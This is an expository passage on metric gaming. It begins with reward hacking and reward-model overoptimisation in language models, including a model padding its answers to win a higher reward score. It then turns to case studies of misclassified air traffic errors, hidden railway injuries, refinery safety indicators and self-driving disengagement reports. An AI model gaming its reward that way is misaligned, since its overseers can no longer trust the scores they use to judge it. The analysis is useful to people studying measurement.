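The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines when developers train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts this pattern. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score, so going from one round to two raises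 the score as much as going from two to four.

### How the variants relate to ratchets, thresholds and output distortion

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, present the four variants and the three public-management effects in one paper but do not connect them. The two lists overlap in places:

| | Threshold effect | Output distortion | Ratchet effect |
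|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Slight: luck puts some providers just over the line | None | None |
| Extremal | Rare, because few push far past the line | Strong when pressure is high, as in the eye clinic | None |
| Causal | Sometimes: staff "correct" a late ambulance's time | Often: a practice refuses advance bookings, which frees no doctor sooner | None |
| Adversarial | Usual | Usual | Partial: managers have their own aims, but the figure is accurate |

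Output distortion is the closest match. In the eye clinic example, a small reward for seeing new patients helped patients and a large one harmed them. The gold score also rises and then falls, for a similar reason. The proxy and the goal improve together until pursuing the proxy starts to crowd out something it doesn't measure. The clinic's staff understood the reward they were responding to, but a language model can distort its output without having any aims of its own, as when it pads its answers because the reward model scores longer answers higher.

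Threshold effects fit the four variants less neatly. Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model has a threshold, since the regulator accepts every option that scores high enough, but the regulator chooses among options that already exist. English ambulance services changed what they did, or what they recorded, to reach the threshold. A threshold can also protect against extremal failure, because a service that stops at 75% never reaches the extremes. The reward models in these experiments had no threshold, so there was always pressure to score higher.

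The public-management list has no equivalent of purely regressional failure, which happens even if no one reacts to the indicator. For example, the hospital at the top of a league table has probably had some good luck, even if every manager is honest and ignores the table.

The ratchet matches none of the four variants. Each variant can occur in a single round, with one proxy and one goal, and makes the proxy overstate how well the goal has been met. A ratchet needs at least two rounds, because people hold back in one round to avoid a higher target in the next. It also lowers the proxy instead of inflating it. A factory that could make 1,250 tractors but makes 1,050 lowers its score and its real output together, so the two still match perfectly.

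The adversarial variant comes closest to describing the tractor factory, because the manager has other aims and knows how the planner will use the figure. It could be stretched to fit by defining the goal as total output over many years, or as knowledge of what the factory can do. Comparing the indicator with the goal would in principle expose any of the four variants, but in the tractor factory the count is correct, and the planner has no evidence of the 200 tractors that the factory didn't make. Retraining a reward model between rounds may resemble raising a target every year, but a language model would have a reason to hold back only if it took later rounds into account.

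## Air traffic errors at Dallas–Fort Worth: reclassified incidents

*Reclassification* means putting a recorded event into a category that does not count, or that counts as less severe, such as moving a late ambulance call into a less urgent group. It is hard to catch because the event is still on file, only judged differently. But at the facility that guides aircraft in and out of Dallas/Fort Worth International Airport, radar and voice recordings let outside experts check each of the managers' judgments.

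### How controllers' errors are graded

American air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, usually 3 miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically near an airport. If two aircraft come closer than that because of something a controller did or failed to do, the incident is an *operational error*. If a pilot caused it, for instance by climbing past the assigned altitude, it is a *pilot deviation*. Some incidents are both. If a review finds that the aircraft stayed far enough apart, the incident is a *non-event*.

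The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, used to grade operational errors by giving points for how close the aircraft came and whether their paths were converging. The FAA's *Operational Error Reporting, Investigation, and Severity Policies* (2007) replaced the points with the percentage of the required separation that remained when the aircraft were closest:

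| Category | Separation that remained |
|---|---|
| A (most severe) | Less than 34% |
| B | 34% to just under 75% |
| C | 75% or more, but less than 90% both horizontally and vertically |
| Proximity event (not an operational error) | 90% or more, either horizontally or vertically |

Managers at the facility supplied the radar data to the calculator that produced the grade. They also decided beforehand whether there had been an error and whose it was. At Dallas, an operations manager reviewed each suspected error first. If he thought it was a controller's or a pilot's error, he met the quality assurance manager and one of the facility's two top managers, and they agreed on a label. If he thought it was a non-event, he and the quality assurance manager could close the case themselves. The quality assurance manager was supposed to check the others' work, but the two top managers, who had an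 interest in a low error count, wrote his performance evaluation.

### Taking the controllers' word

In 2004 Anne Whiteman, an FAA employee at Dallas, reported that managers were covering up errors. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005) confirmed that the facility had failed to investigate suspected errors properly for seven years. Under a previous manager's policy, supervisors asked the controllers involved whether they had kept the aircraft far enough apart, and closed the case if they said yes. Supervisors could replay the recordings only after a controller admitted there might have been an error.

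One supervisor told the investigators that he had replayed them anyway, after a controller almost let one aircraft fly into the side of another. He found several errors. He said the manager shouted at him in the hallway and destroyed his evidence. The manager admitted that he had once destroyed a report of a confirmed error, which he said a supervisor had verified with an unapproved device.

The facility reported two operational errors between January and late June 2004. Then a new manager ordered supervisors to replay the recordings of every suspected error, and the facility reported 36 in the rest of the year, 28 of them moderately severe. The earlier count had depended mostly on whether controllers were willing to admit mistakes.

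National figures suggested that the problem extended beyond Dallas–Fort Worth. The FAA's 20 centres for high-altitude traffic had software that detected errors automatically, while the 504 facilities near airports relied on staff to report their own errors. In fiscal year 2003, the centres handled about a quarter of all traffic but reported 684 errors, compared with 501 at the airport facilities. Per aircraft handled, the centres reported about four times as many. Part of that gap could be real, since high-altitude controllers have to keep aircraft 5 miles apart instead of 3. But pilots and other outsiders were the first to report 22% of the errors at the airport facilities, compared with 4% at the centres, which suggests that staff near airports were missing many errors or not reporting them.

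### The same errors under other labels

After the 2005 inquiry, the Dallas managers did review suspected errors, but they often misclassified them. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) identified 62 misclassified events between November 2005 and July 2007. Managers had recorded 39 as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events. Fifty-two were actually operational errors, including 15 in the two most serious categories. The other ten were operational deviations, in which an aircraft enters another controller's airspace without proper coordination.

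In one category A case, two airliners were approaching parallel runways. The controller cleared the second to approach by sight, although its pilot had not reported seeing the first. The planes came within about two thirds of a mile of each other at the same altitude. Managers recorded the incident as a pilot deviation.

The investigators found that managers had manipulated evidence. The facility had three radar sensors, whose measurements of the same event could differ by as much as 300 feet. Managers often ignored the sensor that fed the controller's screen and used one that showed enough separation. They closed other cases on the grounds that controllers and pilots had coordinated before the aircraft came too close, but recordings showed that they had coordinated afterwards. Managers also ignored safety staff from the FAA's regional office who told them that some incidents classified as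 pilot deviations were obvious controller errors.

Other FAA inspectors had to confirm that the pilot was at fault. But if the airline belonged to a voluntary safety programme, the inspectors assumed that the facility was right and forwarded the report to the programme's officials. If those officials cleared the pilot, they dropped the matter without telling the facility to look again at the controller, so an event could end up attributed to neither the pilot nor the controller. At least three pilots received letters of warning or correction over events that the managers had misclassified.

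After the first inquiry, the FAA promised two years of unannounced visits, but it made the last one in June 2005. Its safety office then sampled radar data remotely and asked the Dallas managers to assess themselves, and the managers reported "100% compliance".

### Intent without a motive

The investigators judged the misclassification intentional because they thought the errors were too obvious for seven experienced managers to mistake for anything else. Two of the managers also said they believed it was their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. Between March and mid-July 2007, 8 of the 32 incidents that Dallas classified as pilot deviations (25%) were really operational errors, compared with 14 of 533 (about 3%) at similar facilities, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

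The investigators could not establish why the managers reclassified the incidents. AIN's *FAA plans changes for error reporting* states that the managers received bonuses for low error counts, but the inspector general found no evidence that pay was a factor. Most FAA employees received a raise if the whole agency met at least 27 of 30 national targets. Only one of those targets concerned operational errors, and Dallas was one of more than 125 facilities of its kind. During the earlier seven years, the region had also offered controllers four hours off if their facility went 90 days without an error. The investigators also discounted this scheme because it lasted only a year and produced a single award at Dallas.

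The managers gained some prestige in August 2007, when the FAA named Dallas its region's large facility of the year, partly for its error count. The investigation was still under way, and the FAA later withdrew the award, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel's Report Substantiates Cover-up of Operational Errors* (2008). The award does not prove that prestige was their motive, and loyalty to the controllers could explain the managers' remarks just as well. Either way, an organisation cannot assume that an indicator is safe from gaming just because nobody's pay depends on it.

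### The audit of other facilities

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009) examined whether other facilities were also mislabeling incidents. The auditors reviewed 166 pilot deviations from 13 randomly chosen facilities, and 206 other events that they picked at ten of them. Only three of these 372 events were mislabeled. One pilot deviation should have been labeled an operational error, and two other events should have been labeled proximity events. The auditors concluded that Dallas was an exception.

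The sample could include only events that someone had recorded, so it provides little information about unreported errors. For four of the pilot deviations, the FAA had already deleted the radar data that would have shown whether the controller was partly to blame. The audit's projection is also hard to reconcile with the earlier inquiry. The audit estimated that facilities outside Dallas had mislabelled between one and seven controller errors as pilot deviations in all of fiscal 2007, whereas the inquiry had counted 14 in four and a half months of that year. The two teams may have classified errors differently or counted different sets of events, but on either figure Dallas was much worse than the other facilities.

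Another finding suggests that failing to look for errors was more common than relabelling them. Facilities near airports had to check two hours of their own radar data every month. In the six months before headquarters began unannounced audits of these checks, the checks found no operational errors. In the three months afterwards, they found ten, plus three proximity events.

The audit also casts doubt on the FAA's own inspections. In March 2007, four months before investigators arrived at Dallas, an FAA team had examined how the facility reviewed incidents and called the process "commendable". The facility had used that process to record 23 of the 62 misclassified events as non-events.

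### Counts after automation

The FAA then changed how it found errors by letting controllers report their own mistakes without punishment and installing software near airports that flags aircraft flying too close together. *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2013) reports that recorded operational errors rose from 1,234 in fiscal 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal 2010. At Dallas they rose from 84 to 143. The software was in full use at 189 sites by January 2012, according to the Durango Herald. The national count rose from 1,895 in 2011 to 4,394 in 2012.

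HeraldNet's *Close calls in U.S. skies increase, FAA says* (2013) takes the jump to mean that there had been many more close calls than the FAA knew about. Earlier undercounting probably does explain most of the jump, but AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* notes that the FAA had also changed some of its definitions. Some of the earlier increase was probably real as well, since the high-altitude centres, which had used automatic detection for years, recorded 39% more errors in 2010 than in 2009. The old counts were too unreliable to show how much of the rise was real.

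Software can detect that two aircraft came too close, but a person still has to classify the event. In 2012 the FAA moved this task from the facilities to three regional offices. This removed the conflict of interest that the inspector general had criticised at Dallas, but it also replaced at least 300 part-time investigators with 16 people. Facility managers complained that the new staff might not know local procedures. The regional staff investigated an automatic alert only if the aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required separation.

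The FAA's new main indicator could improve just because more minor incidents were detected. It measured how many of every 1,000 recorded losses of separation were high-risk, with a target of no more than 20. In 2011 the figure was 24.5, which implies about 46 high-risk events among that year's 1,895. WTVR (2013), a Virginia television station, reports 41 among the 4,394 in 2012, or about 9 per 1,000. If there had been 46 again in 2012, the rate would still have fallen to about 10.5, so nearly all the improvement could have come from detecting more minor incidents.

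### Four forms of reclassification

Reclassification takes four general forms, all of them open to any organisation that sorts its own incidents, including an AI company:

| Form | Example | What an outsider needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving blame | A controller's error becomes a pilot deviation | The recordings, and the account of whoever got the blame |
| Declaring a non-event | Managers use the sensor that shows enough separation | The original data for cases closed without a finding |
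| Lowering severity | Police value a stolen item just below the line for serious theft | An independent grading of cases near the line |
| Redefining the category | Minor operational errors become proximity events | Counts under both the old and the new definition |

Reclassifying an event as a pilot deviation removed it from two indicators. The FAA set limits for category A and B operational errors, but it had no such limit for pilot deviations and did not grade the severity of those that happened in the air. The 2009 audit estimated that a third of the pilot deviations in fiscal 2007 would have been category A or B if controllers had caused them. The FAA rejected the auditors' recommendation to start grading pilot deviations.

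Mislabeling an error at the start was also easier than reclassifying it later. Under the FAA's 2007 rules, a manager who wanted to reclassify an error after reporting it needed three higher offices to review the request. At Dallas, two managers could initially decide that there had been no error.

Redefinition differs from the other three forms because it is public and applies to everyone. When the FAA introduced proximity events, a category for small losses of separation, in June 2007, it removed about 25% of reportable events, according to AVweb's *New FAA Midair Incident Reporting Standards Implemented*. Government Executive's *Changes to FAA error measurements spark questions* (2008) reports 624 category A and B errors under the old system in fiscal 2007 and 342 under the new one in 2008. The controllers' union accused the FAA of making errors seem to fall by changing how it counted them.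 The FAA replied that strong winds or the limits of a radar screen could account for proximity events, and that it still recorded and studied them.

The drop from 624 to 342 does not show whether safety changed, because the two figures come from different scales. But the FAA's conduct does not look much like gaming. It lowered its limit from 655 to 328 to match the new scale, and then exceeded it. It also planned to compare the old and new gradings every month for a year. The new scale was stricter in some cases. Under the old one, the FAA had rated an incident as moderate although two jets were seven seconds from colliding when their pilots swerved. Those jets came closer together than the aircraft in one of the Dallas events that the new scale put in category A.

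Changing what counts as an error can also raise the count. In 2010 the FAA withdrew a waiver that had let aircraft land side by side in Southern California with less than the normal separation. It then recorded 147 of those landings as operational errors, which accounted for almost a quarter of that year's national increase. The next year, a reclassification lowered the count at Charlotte, where controllers had cleared 157 take-offs and landings close to a disabled airliner. Senior officials decided that these had been safe and reclassified them all as non-events.

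### Honest judgment and the fifty-dollar line

The FBI's national crime index used to count thefts only if the property was worth $50 or more. Seidman and Couzens (1974), in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, studied thefts in Washington, D.C. A new police chief took over there in August 1969 and reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime. The share of thefts that police valued at $50 or more had been rising, as one would expect with inflation, but it fell sharply after his appointment. A journalist found thefts that the police had valued at about $49 although insurers had paid the victims several hundred dollars more.

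The police answered that mistakes are inevitable because nobody can value stolen property exactly, but honest mistakes should go in both directions. When auditors revalued a sample of thefts that the police had put between $35 and $65, they found that the police had wrongly placed 64 below the line and only nine above it. Part of that imbalance may have arisen because the auditors used victims' valuations in some cases, and victims have a reason to exaggerate their losses. In 1973 the FBI began to count thefts regardless of value, which removed the reason to undervalue them but gave a stolen candy bar the same weight as a murder.

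The Dallas managers could have defended some individual decisions in a similar way. In September 2006, an operations manager blamed a pilot for turning too slowly, while the investigators' experts concluded that the controller had given the instruction too late. Reasonable people can disagree about such a case. Honest reviewers also make mistakes in the other direction. The 2009 audit found that some FAA inspectors had blamed the controller when the pilot was at fault.

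A manager can therefore lower a count considerably without making a clearly wrong decision. Suppose a facility has 100 suspected errors a year, of which 60 are clear and 40 could reasonably be classified either way. A manager who counts half of the doubtful cases reports 80 errors. One who decides every doubtful case in the controller's favour reports 60, a quarter fewer, and can defend every decision. The investigators could call the Dallas misclassifications intentional partly because the managers had relabelled errors that were far from doubtful. If they had relabelled only doubtful cases, the main evidence of intent would have been that their decisions nearly always favoured the controller.

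Outsiders can show such a pattern only if they can review many past decisions. The FAA kept radar data from facilities near airports for only 45 days, and from high-altitude centres for 15, although inspectors had 90 days to finish investigating a pilot deviation. One incident that whistleblowers reported at Dallas was a suspected operational deviation on July 4, 2006, which managers had closed as a non-event. The investigators could not tell whether the managers were right, because the FAA had deleted the radar data on schedule.

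## Railway and refinery injury rates: leading and lagging indicators

Most workplace injuries leave no independent record like the radar recordings that investigators at Dallas used to check managers' decisions. If a track worker strains his back lifting a rail, the injury enters the statistics only if he tells someone and that person files a report. An injury rate is a lagging indicator because it counts past harm. Safety specialists often advise companies to use leading indicators too, such as the number of inspections completed or people trained. But people can game both kinds. On Britain's railway, a lagging indicator seems to have omitted hundreds of injuries. An oil refinery in Texas had an excellent injury rate and plenty of completed checklists when an explosion there killed 15 people.

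### Missing injuries at Network Rail

Network Rail owns and maintains Britain's railway tracks, signals and bridges. In 2010 it employed about 35,000 people, and another 65,500 worked on its projects for contractors. The law required employers to report deaths, major injuries such as most broken bones, and "over-three-day" injuries, which left someone unable to do all their normal work for more than three days. Network Rail added the three together and divided by the hours worked to get its accident frequency rate, so a death raised the rate by the same amount as an over-three-day injury such as a badly sprained ankle.

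The injury rate fell between 2005 and early 2010. Directors credited their own safety measures, which included better gloves and a ban on using Stanley knives to strip cables. But over-three-day injuries fell much faster than major ones, from about three for every major injury in 2005 to about one by early 2010. Better gloves might prevent cuts without preventing broken legs, but they should then also have made the mildest injuries rarer relative to major ones. Those injuries, which the law did not require the company to report, rose from about 14 for every major injury to 18. The Office of Rail Regulation had mentioned the falling ratio in two earlier annual papers, and in April 2010 it asked the company to look into it.

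*Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (Rail Safety and Standards Board, 2011) estimates that 500 to 600 over-three-day injuries went unreported in five years, which is 37% to 42% of the total for the two divisions that maintain the railway and carry out large projects. Network Rail commissioned the review after pressure from a trade union. The review's range for the whole company is 27% to 34%, and Network Rail's press statement (2011) gave the figure as "around 34%".

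The estimate depends on the assumed ratio of over-three-day injuries to major injuries, which RSSB put at between 2.7 and 3. Going from one end of that range to the other changes the estimate by about 100 injuries, so a ratio of 2, roughly what construction firms reported, would imply only about 260 unreported injuries. However, the national safety regulator thinks construction firms also under-report, and London Underground's track and signalling staff reported five or six over-three-day injuries for every major injury in the two most recent years. Network Rail searched its own records for the five years and found only 76 more cases, but it said that many records lacked the necessary detail and that it could no longer follow up with the people involved.

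Better evidence came after Network Rail reminded staff and contractors of the reporting rules in 2010. In the next 24 weeks, they classed 82 of 801 minor injuries as reportable, compared with 32 of 835 in the same weeks of 2009. The total hardly changed, so many of the reportable injuries missing from earlier figures had probably been recorded in a category that did not count, like the controllers' errors at Dallas.

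Some of the under-reporting was an honest mistake. The accident form asked how many days a worker had lost, so a man who came back the next morning to answer telephones because he could not yet lift anything had lost none, although the law still required his injury to be reported. RSSB concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate, based on 81 interviews and 36 contacts through a confidential reporting line, but acknowledged that the sample was not representative. The figures are good evidence that injuries went unreported, but they can't show how many people hid them on purpose.

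### Certificates, league tables and lost contracts

From 2006, Network Rail rewarded teams with certificates for going 100, 200 and 300 days without a reportable injury, and with branded fleeces and mugs for reaching 365. It posted the number of injury-free days on notice boards under each team manager's name. Some staff wore the fleeces with pride, but managers whose teams had had an accident felt the company was shaming them. People who contacted the confidential line said some managers gave bad shifts or no overtime to staff who reported accidents.

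In October 2007 the maintenance division added a league table of its 40 local units. Managers of units in the bottom ten had to explain themselves to the director of maintenance. In 2009–10 a unit directly lost only 50 points for an over-three-day injury. But if the injury also meant that the people in a typical unit of 430 lost their 365-day certificates, the unit lost another 4,300 points. The lowest-placed unit scored 28,400 that year. When Network Rail later recalculated the 2009–10 table without the injury items, the largest change was for a unit that fell from 29th to 38th, so its injury record had kept it out of the bottom ten.

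Staff and managers had other fears besides the points. After a reportable injury, the team's manager had to travel to London to see the same director. These meetings seem to have been group discussions about safety, but the managers expected a reprimand. Staff also worried about the company's absence policy, under which repeated absences could lead to dismissal. Managers told the reviewers that they would normally make allowances for accidents, but many workers did not know this. During several rounds of reorganisation, people also thought that anyone who reported an accident might be picked for redundancy.

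The league table cannot explain most of the missing injuries, because about 80% of them were in the projects division, which the table did not cover. Most of the people injured there worked for contractors. Network Rail had been comparing contractors' accident rates since 2004, and in 2006 it suspended Carillion, a large contractor, from bidding for new work because of its safety performance. Some in the industry believed that Carillion had suffered partly for reporting its accidents honestly. According to SHP's *Fear led to Network Rail RIDDOR irregularities* (2011), contractors and their workers strongly believed that reporting an injury would make them less likely to get work.

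RSSB found that some contractors had an unwritten policy of not reporting such injuries. Some injured workers were paid to return on light duties so that nobody would record more than three days' absence. Assigning more working hours to a project could also improve the rate without hiding any injuries, since the rate is injuries divided by hours. People on zero-hours contracts may have done as much as 80% of contract work, and they had no guaranteed work and earned nothing while they recovered.

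The reviewers did not think bonuses were an important cause. The formula for directors' bonuses contained no injury target, although a committee could adjust the result. For 2009–10 the committee cut their bonuses by a fifth, mainly over safety, after three workers died. Including the missing injuries would have raised the company's severity-weighted measure of harm by only 5.5%, which would probably not have changed the decision. Lower down, bonuses were more closely linked to injuries. League table scores counted towards local managers' performance ratings, which affected their bonuses, and one contractor's company bonus fell by 10% to 15% after a single reportable injury. As at Dallas, though, people had plenty of reasons unrelated to bonuses to keep a count low.

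### What a year without injuries proves

A single maintenance unit or contractor might have two or fewer reportable injuries in a year. RSSB warned that rates based on so few events were not statistically meaningful, and found no sign that Network Rail routinely tested whether changes in its figures could be due to chance.

A simple calculation shows how little a clean record can prove. Suppose an accident has the same small probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent occasions. The chance that it never happens is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that could plausibly produce a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

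$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, which says that if there are no events in $n$ trials, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For example, a refinery that has gone 30 years without a major explosion could still have a one in ten chance of one each year.

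Under the rule, safety claims about rare events take a very long time to confirm. Engineers would need three million operations without a runway departure to show at 95% confidence that the taxiing aircraft meets its limit of one departure in a million operations. At 1,000 operations a day, that would take more than eight years.

The same reasoning applies to Network Rail's certificates. After the company had added the missing injuries it could identify, its accident frequency rate for 2009–10 was 0.18 per 100,000 hours. The table assumes that each person works 1,800 hours a year:

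| | Team of 30 | Local unit of 430 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked in a year | 54,000 | 774,000 |
| Expected reportable injuries at the average rate | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Chance of a year without one | 91% | 25% |
| The same chance if the work is twice as dangerous | 82% | 6% |
| Highest rate consistent with no injuries (95% confidence) | 31 times the average | 2.2 times the average |

Nine out of ten average teams would have no reportable injuries in the year, but so would eight out of ten teams whose work was twice as dangerous. The certificates given to small teams therefore mostly rewarded luck. A clean year is stronger evidence of safety for a unit of 430, but three quarters of average units that size would not have one. These figures assume that injuries happen independently. If one accident can injure several people, a clean year is even weaker evidence of safety.

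Low counts are also easy to falsify. A unit with two reportable injuries can halve its rate by hiding one, which may require only one person to keep quiet. A company with 600 leaks a year would have to hide 300 to do the same, with the help of many more people.

A small count also creates a threshold effect. RSSB heard that a contractor could exceed its limit for the whole year after very few injuries. Further injuries would then not affect whether it met the target, so it might pay less attention to preventing them.

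### The injury rate at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery, the third largest in the United States, were restarting a 170-foot tower that separates liquids used to make petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while the outlet valve was closed. A faulty gauge showed the level falling, and a high-level alarm did not go off. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of an old vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors in or around temporary trailers, some of which stood about 120 feet from the base of the stack.

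According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), BP misjudged the danger at the refinery because of its low injury rate. In July 2004 the site's managers told a senior executive that the rate was the "best ever", and Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, notes that it was a third of the industry average. In 2004 BP paid a bonus to everyone who worked at the refinery because the rate had improved, although three people had died there. The official American injury rate excludes deaths, and BP's version counted a death the same as any other injury.

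Most refinery injuries come from falls, vehicles and other hazards that exist in many workplaces. Preventing them is called *personal safety*. *Process safety* means preventing leaks, fires and explosions in the plant itself, which are much rarer but can kill many people at once. A harness protects a worker from a fall but doesn't stop a tower from overflowing. Hopkins draws a comparison with airlines, where nobody would judge flight safety by how often employees get hurt at work.

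The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety (quoted in Izundu). A BP safety executive told the CSB that the company's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved.

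The reported injury rate may also have been too low. A week before the explosion, the refinery's own safety plan warned that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". Nobody knows how many injuries this affected. But better injury reporting would not have solved the main problem, because even an accurate rate would have given BP little information about the tower.

Other figures were much better indicators of the danger. Leaks and other accidental releases rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, but BP did not use the figure to manage the refinery. The control system's records were even more specific, showing that the liquid in the tower had risen above the gauge's range in more than three quarters of restarts over the previous five years. Operators had not reported this, and managers had not looked at the records. An indicator based on them would have given frequent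 readings, been hard to suppress, and measured the right hazard.

### Completed paperwork

The refinery also tracked leading indicators, including the share of process-safety tasks, such as fixing problems found in an audit, that staff had closed. The target was 90%. In 2003 BP removed this measure from its bonus formula, and the share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the bonus formula.

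The fall has two possible explanations. Staff may have stopped doing some useful work once nobody paid them for it, in which case the bonus had been improving safety. Or they may have been closing tasks carelessly to earn the bonus, so that 95% had always been too high. The figure alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because a task counts as closed however well someone did it.

The second explanation is plausible because the CSB found that staff at Texas City habitually ticked off work that nobody had done properly. They ticked off a safety check on where to put the trailers without seriously analysing the hazard, and during the restart they ticked off critical steps they had not completed. Someone had also marked out-of-date restart instructions as current.

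Network Rail's league table had similar weaknesses, because most of its items were leading indicators. Units earned a point for each hazard they removed from the railway. Managers told the reviewers that another unit had found a group of discarded hypodermic needles and claimed a point for every needle. Visits and safety tours by senior local managers earned about 40% of the average unit's points in 2009–10, and a tour earned the same number of points whether it was thorough or brief. The middle unit scored about 10,000 points per 100 staff in 2008–09, and the worst unit scored 28,400 the next year. The division had changed the scoring in between, so the increase does not show that units were inflating their scores or that the railway had become safer.

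### Hopkins on what indicators should measure

Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argues that a safety indicator should show how well alarms, relief valves, procedures and other controls against accidents are working, and that it matters little whether the indicator is leading or lagging. He found that both the Baker panel and a British guide for the chemical industry used the two terms inconsistently. The panel criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators, but the most important new indicator it recommended was a count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries, most of which are lagging on any definition. Hopkins thinks BP's real mistake was using an indicator of personal safety to judge process safety.

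The labels "leading" and "lagging" cause confusion because the same event can be both. A leak, for example, is a lagging indicator of a failed pipe or valve and a leading indicator of an explosion.

Hopkins replaces the two labels with three types of indicator. The last column of the table adds ways in which each could be gamed:

| Type | Example | How to improve it without improving safety |
|---|---|---|
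| Safety activity | Share of alarm tests done on time | Rush the tests, or tick the box without testing |
| Failures found by testing | Share of alarms that fail a test | Test gently, or repair alarms just before the test |
| Failures in use | Number of alarms that fail when needed | Leave failures out of the records |

The difference between the first two types is easy to overlook. Suppose one plant tests all 200 of its alarms on time and finds that 30 do not work. Another tests only 160 of its 200 on time and finds that two do not work. The first plant has been running with 15% of its alarms broken. The second has probably been safer, although nobody knows the condition of its other 40 alarms. A company that reports only the share of tests done on time, a measure of activity, would still rank the first plant higher.

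Hopkins prefers to count failures in use whenever they happen often enough to give a meaningful rate, because each one brings the plant closer to disaster. If they are too rare, he would move back to test results or activities, but only as far as needed to find something that can be counted. The right indicator therefore depends on the organisation's size. A national regulator may be able to use an industry's death rate, while a single refinery may need to count leaks. He adds that if mines hold more safety audits but just as many miners die, nobody should conclude that the mines have become safer.

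The usual argument for leading indicators is that harm comes too late to be a useful guide. The CSB repeats the common warning that relying on lagging indicators alone is like driving while looking only in the rear-view mirror, and it recommends using both kinds. Hopkins agrees that companies must look for warnings before a disaster, but replies that a lagging indicator can show the current state of safety well if the events it counts are frequent. BP had 607 leaks in a year, so it did not have to wait for an explosion to see that its controls were getting worse.

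Hopkins's article prompted a 2009 special issue of the journal *Safety Science*, in which academics and practitioners gave conflicting views of the distinction between leading and lagging indicators. Industry kept the two terms. Chemical Processing's *Bolster Your Lead Process Safety Metrics* describes a four-tier system, with two lagging tiers for losses of containment and two leading tiers, and criticizes companies for still concentrating on the lagging ones. A company that followed Hopkins might use many of the same indicators, but it would choose them by asking which control each one tests, rather than to fill a quota of leading and lagging figures.

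### Hiding failures and inflating activity

Hopkins thinks activity counts are especially easy to game because people can do it in good conscience. Suppose a trainer has 40 hours and can teach ten people at a time. Eight-hour courses would reach 50 people, and two-hour courses would reach 200. If the company rewards the number trained, a manager may choose the shorter course and sincerely believe it is more efficient. The attendance records are all accurate, but the indicator has distorted the manager's behaviour. By contrast, understating equipment failures takes some dishonesty, which Hopkins expects to deter people.

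Network Rail is a difficult case for this argument. If RSSB is right that most of the missing injuries were left out deliberately, having to be dishonest did not stop people from omitting hundreds of them. People could also leave injuries out without feeling dishonest. Managers deciding whether an injury was reportable had to judge whether someone could have done all of their normal work, sometimes on days when that person was not even at work. Many managers misunderstood the rule, and those under pressure had little reason to correct the mistake. Hopkins made his claim mainly about equipment failures, which are usually easier to define than injuries. But even fires have to be defined, and the Baker panel's count included a short circuit in a 120-volt switch but not a fire in an office rubbish bin.

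More severe failures are also harder to hide. A strained back may involve only the injured worker and his manager, so it is easier to hide than a broken leg, which usually involves a hospital. Network Rail's internal safety reports left out 75 major injuries over the five years, about 14% of the true total, compared with an estimated 37% to 42% of over-three-day injuries in the two divisions. The company thought the missing major injuries were mostly due to classification mistakes and poor checks between databases. But major injuries are also rarer, so their counts take longer to show a change.

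These cases do not show that leading indicators are generally easier or harder to game than lagging ones. The most vulnerable lagging indicator is a small count of minor harm that depends on reports from people who might suffer for making them, and the most vulnerable leading indicator is a count of activities that ignores their quality. The tower's level readings avoided both problems, because a computer recorded them at every restart and they showed directly whether the operators were keeping the liquid at a safe level. Rewarding good readings could still have led someone to tamper with the gauge or argue about what level was safe, but either would have been harder than recording an activity as done.

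RSSB recommended that Network Rail keep measuring injury rates but stop using them as targets, and remove them from bonus schemes and managers' personal objectives. It also recommended that the company have the data independently audited and consider using more leading indicators. By then Network Rail had already rewritten the league table for 2010–11. The new version had ten items, all for positive safety actions, and no longer deducted points for injuries. It also stopped units from counting needles one by one. This removed one reason to hide injuries, but a unit's position now depended entirely on the kind of indicator that Hopkins considers easiest to inflate in good conscience.

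## Self-driving car reports: disengagements and crash disclosures

Engineers first standardised safety performance indicators (SPIs) in UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars. But for years, outsiders mostly compared these cars by a cruder measure, the miles a company's test cars drove per *disengagement*. A disengagement happens when the self-driving system fails and shuts off, or when a human driver has to take over for safety. California, which collected the data, abandoned the measure in 2026.

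### What California counted

From 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report their disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined these as events in which the technology failed or safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". Companies had to describe the cause of each disengagement, the type of road, and whether the car or a person initiated it. They also had to report how many miles each car drove autonomously each month.

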